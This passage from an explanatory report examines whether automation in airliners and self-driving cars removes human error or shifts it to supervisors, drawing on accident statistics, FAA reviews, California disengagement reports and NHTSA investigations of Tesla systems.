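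Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot steers, and the autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, for example to hold a set speed. The flight management system stores the route that the pilots enter on a keyboard and can guide the other two along it.

Pilots still do much of the job. They program the route, choose the automation modes, follow air traffic control instructions, check that the aircraft does what they intended, and take over when something fails. They also usually land by hand. Automatic landings need specially equipped runways, and the conditions that require them are rare, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a review for the FAA by regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers.

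### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Flying is now very safe. Airlines had 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), which reports figures from the airlines' trade association. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people, most of them in two crashes.

To see what automation contributed, it helps to compare aircraft with different cockpits. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts jets with more than 40 seats into four generations and gives a ten-year average for each:

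| Generation | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 (from 1964) | more elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 (from 1980) | electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (from 1988) | fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

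In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. With envelope protection, the computers also limit commands that would stall the aircraft or otherwise take it outside safe bounds.

The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when training and air traffic control were also different, so they are weak evidence of the cockpit's effect. The fairest comparison in the table is between generations 3 and 4, which flew during the same ten years. Generation 4's fatal accident rate was about a third of generation 3's.

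This analysis comes from Airbus, whose aircraft made 79 percent of the generation 4 flights in 2025. Two of its choices favour generation 4. It leaves out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. It also puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3. That is defensible, since the MAX updates a 1960s design, but the automatic function involved in its two fatal crashes was new. By a rough estimate, counting the 787 crash and moving the MAX to generation 4 would narrow the gap between the two generations from threefold to about twofold.

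Differences between cockpits don't explain all of the remaining gap. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft, but one was a collision with a military helicopter, and the other two involved cargo aircraft. Airlines that fly newer aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance.

The types of accident that became rarer are better evidence. In "controlled flight into terrain", a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually without realising how close it is. The fatal rate for these accidents was 87 percent lower in generation 3 than in generation 2, as we would expect if map displays and terrain warnings helped. Fatal loss of control in flight, which envelope protection is meant to prevent, was 91 percent less common in generation 4 than in generation 3. Over the last ten years, its rate was 0.06 per million flights in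 generation 3 and zero in generation 4. That difference is more than half of the overall gap of 0.10 between the two generations.

A ten-year window can make a rare kind of accident seem never to happen. It excludes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, a generation 4 aircraft, after a loss of control. Across all generations, loss of control still caused more fatal accidents in the past 20 years than any other category.

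### How much of the fall belongs to automation

Airbus gives technology only part of the credit. Airlines began to train crews systematically in communication and teamwork in the 1980s, and later adopted formal systems for finding and managing risks before they led to accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also attributes the safety record to better aircraft systems, training, professional skill, air traffic procedures and safety data. More reliable equipment also means that crews face fewer emergencies that they could mishandle.

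The timing doesn't point to automation as the only cause either. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) notes that the worldwide accident rate for commercial jets had stayed at about two to three per million departures for 20 years. Flight management systems and fly-by-wire both arrived during that period. The new aircraft generally had better records than the old ones but made up only part of the fleet. The overall rate improved greatly only later, as they replaced older aircraft and the other changes took effect.

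Much of the best evidence concerns systems that monitor the pilot, such as terrain warnings and envelope protection, like the ground proximity warnings that Wiener and Curry credited. A fall in crashes into terrain is therefore good evidence that automatic checks on pilots prevent accidents, but weaker evidence that automatic flying does.

Autopilots probably helped as well. The FAA's 1996 review says that airlines originally adopted them largely to land in poor visibility, and that they turned out to have very significant safety benefits throughout flight. It doesn't estimate how many accidents they prevented, and the accident rates don't show this either, because airlines introduced autopilots alongside so many other changes.

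### What the FAA's reviews found

The crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people, prompted the 1996 review. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reports that the crew accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing while landing by hand. They tried to keep descending and then engaged the autopilot, which was still in that mode and trimmed the nose up while they pushed it down. The aircraft eventually stalled.

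The FAA team concluded that modern flight decks had reduced or eliminated some types of crew error and introduced others. Pilots from many airlines said their automation had surprised them, which is the mode confusion that Woods and Sarter studied. According to Gawron, incorrect settings featured in 28 percent of the reports the team analysed, improper use of systems in 15 percent, and lack of mode awareness in 6 percent. The last figure may be too low, since pilots can't easily report something they were unaware of.

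For the 2013 review, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports from pilots and controllers, and data from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights. Mode selection errors occurred in 27 percent of the accidents, and pilots were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter. In more than half, investigators had found that the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning too detached from the flying to be ready to take over.

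Following procedures did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. The observers' notes showed that pilots could call out and cross-check each mode correctly and still end up on the wrong flight path. Crews that avoided trouble anticipated what a mode would do next and discussed it beforehand in more detail than the rules required. Several airlines told the group that they had put too much emphasis on calling out modes and not enough on watching where the aircraft was going.

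These percentages show that supervision errors are sometimes fatal, but not how common they are, because the group selected accidents that involved managing the flight path. The sample is also small, and 27 percent of 26 accidents is only seven cases.

A rise in the percentage of accidents related to automation would not show that automation had increased the total. Suppose that airlines have 100 accidents a year, ten of them related to automation. Better equipment then cuts the total to 20, of which eight are related to automation. The share has risen from 10 to 40 percent, although there are fewer accidents of both kinds. The reviews support the claim that some errors moved, while the accident rates suggest that the total number of errors fell.

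### Three ways to lose an aircraft

The crash of Air France 447 shows what can happen when pilots suddenly have to take over from automation. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without stall protection. The crew had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without reliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The crew did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

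Air France 447 belongs to the qm term of the net-error formula, qm + (1 − q)n, because the equipment failed and the crew did not correct the failure in time. They noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they failed to diagnose the problem and control the aircraft. Envelope protection could not help because it depended on the same sensors that had failed. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had similar trouble when all their airspeed readings were wrong, and most came close to a stall.

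Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but his inputs had put it in a mode that left the thrust at idle. The aircraft became too slow and too low, and the crew abandoned the landing too late. Gawron quotes the US accident investigators, who listed the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's poor monitoring among the causes. They also blamed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

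This accident illustrates the other part of the formula, (1 − q)n. The autothrottle worked as designed, but the crew misunderstood it and spoiled a landing that could have gone well.

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the equipment gave wrong commands that the crews could not permanently stop. A function called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS imitated an aircraft rather than a pilot, because Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*.

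On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a sensor on the left side sent false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall that was not happening, and other alerts followed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down in response to the same false readings.

A pilot who pulls back on the column of a 737 can normally stop the stabiliser from moving the nose down. Barshi and colleagues point out that this did not work while MCAS was active, because Boeing had disabled the switch that made it work. To the crew, who had never heard of MCAS, pulling back would sometimes stop the movement and sometimes do nothing. The captain still countered MCAS with a thumb switch after each of 21 activations. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived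 into the sea.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly. In the formula, this assumes a low m. But MCAS repeated its error, so the crew had to correct it again and again. If a crew fails to correct one activation in 50, and each activation is independent, the chance of missing at least one of 21 is

1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 0.35

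Even a small chance of missing each activation can add up to a large chance of missing at least one during a flight. The crew of the second aircraft, which crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, so knowing about the system may not have been enough.

### The errors that nobody counts

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on a flight the evening before it crashed. The crew of that flight switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. Their flight became well known only because investigators looked into the next day's crash.

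Most successful rescues leave much less of a record. The FAA team observed in 1996 that crews' expertise or the design of the system usually stops a chain of errors before it becomes an accident. It recommended finding ways to measure the errors that people intercept and the accidents they prevent. In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group still found very few sources of data on what crews do right.

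Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of the observed flights. Most of these malfunctions were probably minor, so we can't count each one as an accident that a pilot prevented. Observers also recorded unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is not settled on its proper path or speed before landing. Of these, 87 percent ended in a landing within all the limits, and another 10 percent ended in a safe landing outside some limit, for example slightly too far along the runway. An accident count would include none of these landings.

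The more serious cases give a crude estimate of how often crews fail to handle a malfunction. Malfunctions played a part in 15 percent of the 26 accidents, or about four, and in more than half of the 20 major incidents, in which the pilots coped. Some of those pilots had no checklist for the failure and relied on their own knowledge and skill. If these were all the serious malfunctions, crews would have failed to handle fewer than 30 percent of them. The true rate must be far lower, since investigators never hear about most of the malfunctions that crews handle well. The estimate also covers failures of aircraft equipment in general, not only automation.

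Cases where automation prevents harm are just as hard to count. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the captain ditched the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River and everyone survived. Investigators found that the envelope protection helped by limiting how far the wing could tilt towards a stall. The records count this flight as an accident, but they may omit flights on which the same protection prevents a stall and the crew lands normally.

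These gaps matter less for measuring net error than for separating the contributions of automation and pilots. The accident rate already includes everything that automation prevented and everything that the crew caught, so a fall in the rate is a fall in net error. But the rate doesn't show how much each contributes to safety, which we would need to know before removing either one.

### One pilot at the controls

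Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights, one pilot fly during the cruise with the autopilot engaged while the other sleeps. The European regulator, EASA, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

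One difficulty is that a pilot flying alone may fall ill or fall asleep. Simulator research suggests that a fellow pilot notices an incapacitated pilot after about 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no single device that could detect as many kinds of impairment as a fellow pilot can. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes could take much longer to notice. In one experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

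A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated failure, one pilot selected the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake remained until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. In the formula, a second pilot can reduce m by noticing faults in the aircraft's systems and n by noticing the first pilot's mistakes.

Waking the second pilot does not restore this protection right away, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the waking pilot from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to obey. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act.

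Not every result went against the idea. Crews responded to an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as without one, although the experiment was small and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of the new systems they hope will replace some of the second pilot's work. The researchers therefore concluded only that they lacked evidence of equal safety, and did not estimate how many more accidents there would be.

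In Skitka's experiment with students, adding a second supervisor made no significant difference. That result may not apply to airline pilots, who train to divide their work and challenge each other's decisions.

EASA has put its plans for single-pilot cruise on hold after deciding that they need further research and new technology, as AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports. The systems it wants first include tools to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs at stake, while manufacturers have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Settling the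 dispute would require data on how often a second pilot prevents an accident, which airlines seldom record.

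## What disengagement reports show about handover to drivers

Airlines seldom record the errors that their pilots catch, but for about a decade California required a similar record from companies that tested self-driving cars. They had to report each disengagement, in which the system or the test driver switched off the automated driving. The reports seem to show how often people had to take over, but they can't show whether a car copied its errors from human drivers, because companies did not have to explain how they had trained the software.

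### What companies had to report

In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver. Seven companies filed the first disengagement reports on 1 January 2016: Bosch, Delphi, Google, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla and Volkswagen. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) covers all seven reports, though Tesla had no disengagements to report because it had not tested on public streets.

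*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements that occurred because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For cars without a driver, a disengagement counted if the safety of the occupants or the public required it. Companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. They also reported their miles for each month.

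A driver who switched the system off at the end of a shift did not need to report it. In less obvious cases, each company decided whether safety had required the driver to take over. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out the cases in which nothing bad would have happened, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US transportation department. Simulation is a reasonable way to set aside needless takeovers, but it makes the count depend on the company's own simulator.

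The rule also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, cars in service under a deployment permit, and any system below SAE Level 3, which includes the driver assistance in customers' cars.

### The last report

The last annual report covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, about twice the 4.5 million that California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives for the year before. Most of the increase came from cars with nobody at the wheel, which drove 4.192 million miles, up from about 553,000, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).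 So for nearly half of the test miles, there was no driver in the car who could take over.

The usual summary of these reports is the number of miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...* used the department's data to compare two years of tests by Nuro, a self-driving company:

| Nuro | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 210,544 | 157,561 |
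| Disengagements | 103 | 244 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,044 | 646 |

Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025. At its 2024 rate it would have had about 77, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treats the change as a warning about safety. The totals are consistent with worse software, but also with testing on harder roads or telling drivers to take over sooner, either of which Nuro may have done while it was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid.

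### Who took over, and why

Khan and colleagues analysed the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated 86 percent of them. The reports therefore mostly record people correcting a system that was still running, and contain fairly few handovers in which a driver responded to an alarm.

But the reports don't show how good drivers are at noticing errors. Companies had told their test drivers to disengage if they had any doubt, and Khan and colleagues note that many takeovers were precautionary. We can't calculate the miss rate from the 86 percent, because it is a share of the takeovers that happened and leaves out the errors drivers failed to notice.

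Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) found much the same split in reports from 2014 to 2020, in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*. They kept 14,282 reports, in which test drivers initiated more than 80 percent of disengagements. More than 75 percent of disengagements involved errors in how the system perceived its surroundings, located itself, planned or controlled the car.

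It is hard to learn more about the causes because companies wrote so little. The reports for 2022 and 2023 contain only 542 different descriptions, about 4 percent of the number of reports. Most reports repeat a stock phrase. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study that began with 159,840 disengagements and excluded about 147,000 from two companies, partly because every human takeover had the same label, "operator takeover".

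One company can also dominate the totals. Apple filed 73 percent of the reports for 2022 and 49 percent of those for 2023. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause over the two years was a wrong prediction of what another road user would do, at 24 percent. But Apple's percentages imply that it filed more than nine-tenths of the reports citing that cause. Apple attributed 25 percent of its disengagements to prediction in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023, while the share it attributed to planning fell from 32 to about 8 percent. Its cars may have changed, or its drivers may have begun to describe the same problems differently. Khan and colleagues noticed that the prompts companies gave their drivers for these descriptions changed between the two years.

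### How quickly test drivers took over

Early reports also had to include the time the driver took to regain manual control, as Dinges and Durisek (2019) note in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*. Google's drivers took 0.84 seconds on average after an alert, and never more than 2.2 seconds. The average was 0.86 seconds at Mercedes-Benz and 3.06 seconds at Volkswagen. Delphi reported less than a second wherever it had a measurement.

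These figures are close to a best case, because the test drivers were trained and were watching for trouble. Delphi's drivers kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the switch that turned the system off. Lv and colleagues also note that the companies had no standard way to measure takeover time and did not adequately explain their methods.

Volkswagen's average leaves out three values: 29 seconds, 737 seconds and 14,284 seconds (almost four hours). The two longest can hardly be emergency takeovers, but the 29 seconds might have been one. An average that excludes the slowest responses leaves out the cases most likely to end in a crash.

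A car can travel a long way during even a quick takeover. At 70 miles per hour, it covers about 26 metres in 0.84 seconds and about 96 metres in 3.06 seconds. In October 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. According to the State Assembly's paper, a rounding error had made the software shut itself down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. A safety driver would have had to notice the shutdown, take the wheel and steer away in that time.

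### Why understanding the road takes longer

Takeover time is usually measured up to the moment the driver touches the controls, which a trained person can do almost by reflex when an alarm sounds. Choosing what to do next takes more information. Suppose the alarm sounds because roadworks block the lane ahead. The driver has to see the obstruction, judge how quickly it is approaching, check for a gap in the next lane and work out whether the car behind will close it. One glance can show where another car is, but judging its speed means watching it for a moment. A driver who was following the traffic already knows much of this when the alarm sounds, but one who was reading a message has to gather all of it while driving the car manually.

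Bainbridge described this problem in plant operators who took over after a sudden alarm. It also means that a driver can have a short takeover time and still take over badly. Zhang, Yang and Zhou summarise an experiment by Du and colleagues in which people took over less well when they had less time, a heavier mental workload or denser oncoming traffic. These conditions make it harder to decide what to do with the wheel, even though it is no harder to reach.

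Favaro (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, had forty people drive a realistic simulator in which the automation disengaged. The researchers recorded the drivers' response times, their use of the steering, throttle and brakes, and how far the car drifted from the centre of its lane. The car's speed at disengagement significantly affected both response times and drift. Favaro suggests a maximum speed for automated driving that relies on a human backup, perhaps below the ordinary speed limit. The results did not support an age limit.

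The largest body of evidence covers only how quickly drivers take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, people took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them rather than only a visual signal or nothing. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another task they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

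Drivers may respond faster in an emergency because they have to, so the finding on urgency doesn't show that they understand the situation any sooner. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread of times. A design that adds a second to the average may therefore add several seconds for the slowest drivers. Two of the researchers stressed in a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), that individual drivers could be much slower than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They also noted that the meta-analysis had examined how long people took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards.

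People perceive less risk in a simulator than on a real road, but the participants in simulator experiments are closer to ordinary customers than professional test drivers who are ready to intervene. The test reports probably underestimate how long a customer would need to take over, though we can't calculate precisely how much from the experiments.

### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure of error

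Disengagement reports can't show whether automation removed error or moved it to the supervisor. To tell whether it removed error, we would need to know how often a person driving the same miles alone would have made a harmful mistake. We would also need to know how many of the system's errors the driver missed, and how often a takeover caused a new problem, to tell whether error had moved. The reports contain none of these figures. They count a takeover in which the driver swerves towards another car as one disengagement, the same as a takeover that prevents a crash.

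The count can even move in the wrong direction. Let q now be the number of errors per mile that need a takeover, and c the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile, with m still the miss rate. If missed errors lead to no takeover at all, then

disengagements per mile = q(1 − m) + c

missed errors per mile = qm

As the driver becomes less attentive, m rises. Missed errors go up, but disengagements go down, which makes the car look better. In this invented example, two drivers each supervise the same software for 100,000 miles:

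| | Attentive driver | Less attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that need a takeover | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught in time | 95 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 20 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 105 | 20 |
| Disengagements | 200 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 1,000 |

The less attentive driver misses four times as many errors but scores twice as well. Much of the difference comes from the attentive driver's caution, but if neither driver took over unnecessarily, the less attentive one would still score higher, at about 1,250 miles to 1,050. Some missed errors end in a crash, which companies have to report separately. Many others cause no harm because the road is empty or someone else brakes, and these may leave no record.

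Routes also affect the score. The Robot Report notes that some companies test on quieter public roads and so have fewer problems than a company in a busy city centre. In the last report, Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo 19,234, but this doesn't show that Zoox's software was three times as good. The DMV said that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

A trend within one company is somewhat more informative if its routes and instructions stay the same. Between the last quarters of 2014 and 2015, Google's average rose from 744 miles per disengagement to more than 2,800. Disengagements triggered by the system detecting a failure fell from one in 1,026 miles to one in 5,749. These don't depend on a driver's caution, so the drop is fairly good evidence that the technology was failing less often. However, a company can also change how readily its software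 signals a failure.

The companies had complained about the measure for years, but Claims Journal (2020) pointed out that it was the only standardised one available to the public in the US.

### What replaced the reports

California ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons and reveal little about safety. The companies had an interest in losing an embarrassing number, but on this point they were largely right. Companies now report four main kinds of data in its place:

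- **System failures:** a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Hard braking:** a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Immobilised vehicles:** a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
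- **Miles travelled** in automated mode.

Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on test cars began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on cars in service were due by 30 September. Companies must also submit crash reports and any traffic violation notices that police issue to their cars.

The new data should be better. Companies fill in standard templates, and for test cars they give the time and coordinates of each event. Hard braking has a numerical threshold, so the count doesn't depend on how nervous a test driver is. Companies also report immobilised vehicles, which affect other road users and which the DMV previously knew of only through social media and news reports.

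The change also extends the data beyond professional test drivers to some customers. Makers of Level 3 cars in service must report when a user takes over in response to a system failure. But for privately owned cars, the maker can leave out the time and place, which will make it hard to study what the driver faced. The State Assembly's paper lists only one company with a permit to deploy a Level 3 car.

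The rule change mainly removes information about errors that only the driver noticed. The California DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, though the rule's actual wording was narrower. The new rule counts a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. Drivers initiated 86 percent of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, so a large share of such events may now go unreported. Many of these takeovers were unnecessary, but in others the car will have misjudged a gap while all its equipment was working. Companies will have to decide whether such a misjudgement counts as degraded performance, and different companies may decide differently.

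The other measures can also miss a confident mistake. In late 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car can drive through a construction zone without braking hard, stopping or detecting a malfunction. A police notice might record the mistake if an officer sees it. The count of hard braking also includes cases where the car was right to brake, such as for a child in the road.

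None of the new measures gives a miss rate or a takeover time. They also aren't comparable with the old series, so a fall in reported events after April 2026 would not show that the cars had improved.

### Takeovers in ordinary driver assistance

California's takeover reports still cover only Level 3 and above, so they leave out the Level 2 systems in customers' cars, where supervision matters most because the driver is the only safeguard. The test reports partly fill this gap. Lv and colleagues argue that the cars in the first reports were in effect operating at Level 2, since the driver had to watch constantly and take over immediately. But those drivers were a select group. Under California's 2018 rules, a test driver needed training, three years of driving experience, a nearly clean licence and no drink-driving offence in the previous ten years.

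To learn how ordinary owners handle takeovers, the public can use simulator experiments and federal crash reports, which include crashes with driver assistance engaged. The crash reports cover some cases where the driver took over too late or not at all, but not the successful takeovers, so we can't use them to work out what share of the system's errors drivers catch. Carmakers may know more. But if Tesla published the miles between interventions that its engineers reportedly tracked, the figure would have the same flaw as miles per disengagement, probably to a greater degree, because owners vary more than trained test drivers in how closely they watch the road.

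## Crash rates with and without a supervising driver

If automation moves errors to the people who supervise it, a car that drives without a supervisor should avoid some of the errors that occur with one. On US roads, many owners now use driver assistance (Level 2), which a driver must supervise, while robotaxis (Level 4) carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Comparing their crash records is the nearest thing to a natural test of whether automation moves errors, though the cars also differ in many other ways.

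### Driver assistance against crash avoidance alone

Cars with driver assistance usually also have crash avoidance features, so a fair test has to separate the effects of the two. Automatic emergency braking, for example, acts only when a collision is close, while driver assistance works continuously. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of BMW and Nissan cars that tried to isolate the effect of driver assistance, one by IIHS and one by its sister organisation HLDI, which analyses insurance claims.

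HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Neither adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, nor Nissan's full driver assistance reduced claims further. BMW and Mini cars with warnings and braking had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. BMW's driver assistance added no statistically significant reduction.

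Insurance claims don't show whether driver assistance was on during a crash, and most drivers use it only occasionally, so a real benefit could be too small to detect in the claims. If all miles were equally risky and a system halved the crash rate while it was on, using it for a tenth of miles would reduce total crashes by only 5 percent.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for a hidden benefit of this kind in police reports from 17 states, counting only crashes that driver assistance might prevent. Rogues with driver assistance had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54 percent fewer for those with warnings, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. Driver assistance may not explain the difference, because the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. The differences were also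 greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with driver assistance were more likely to have good headlights. In the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

These results could fit either a system that prevents some lapses and encourages others or one that has little effect on lapses. The cars were five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may do better. The clearest reductions came from features that monitor the driver, as terrain warnings monitor pilots.

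### Drivers who stop watching

IIHS and MIT ran a month-long field trial with 20 volunteers. Drivers with a Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the start. The trial was small, but it recorded everyday driving.

Federal investigators found similar inattention in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's breakdown, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 78 incidents, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer out of danger, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

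Like other crash reports, these figures leave out successful takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers miss hazards. They show only that drivers sometimes miss hazards in plain view. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak controls on attention could lead to "foreseeable driver disengagement" and avoidable crashes. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen those controls. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate and listed 20 crashes.

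Professional supervisors can fail in the same way. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a test driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the test driver to intervene. The driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the collision.

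The crash falls under the qm term of the net-error formula because the software erred and the supervisor missed the error. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its test drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

### Full Self-Driving and the time to react

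Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, but it is still Level 2. NHTSA has two open investigations into how FSD behaves on the road. In both, it is examining in part whether even an attentive driver would have had enough time and information to step in.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. A driver can see fog but has no direct way to tell how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they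 were responsible for intervening.

In the other investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved cars that went through red lights or entered an oncoming lane, sometimes with little warning to the driver. NHTSA is therefore asking whether sudden manoeuvres by the system "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, asking drivers to pay more attention would not be enough to prevent these violations.

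Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Repeated failures there look more like FSD having trouble recognising a particular signal than copying a general human habit of running red lights, which we would expect to cause violations at many intersections. NHTSA has not published a cause.

Some of the other evidence is harder to interpret. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Two months later, TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* described two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. The website Electrek had matched both to redacted federal reports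 that suggest driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact, but this doesn't show that the system stopped either car. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report more such matches and question how much the public can learn from redacted records.

### The crash in Katy

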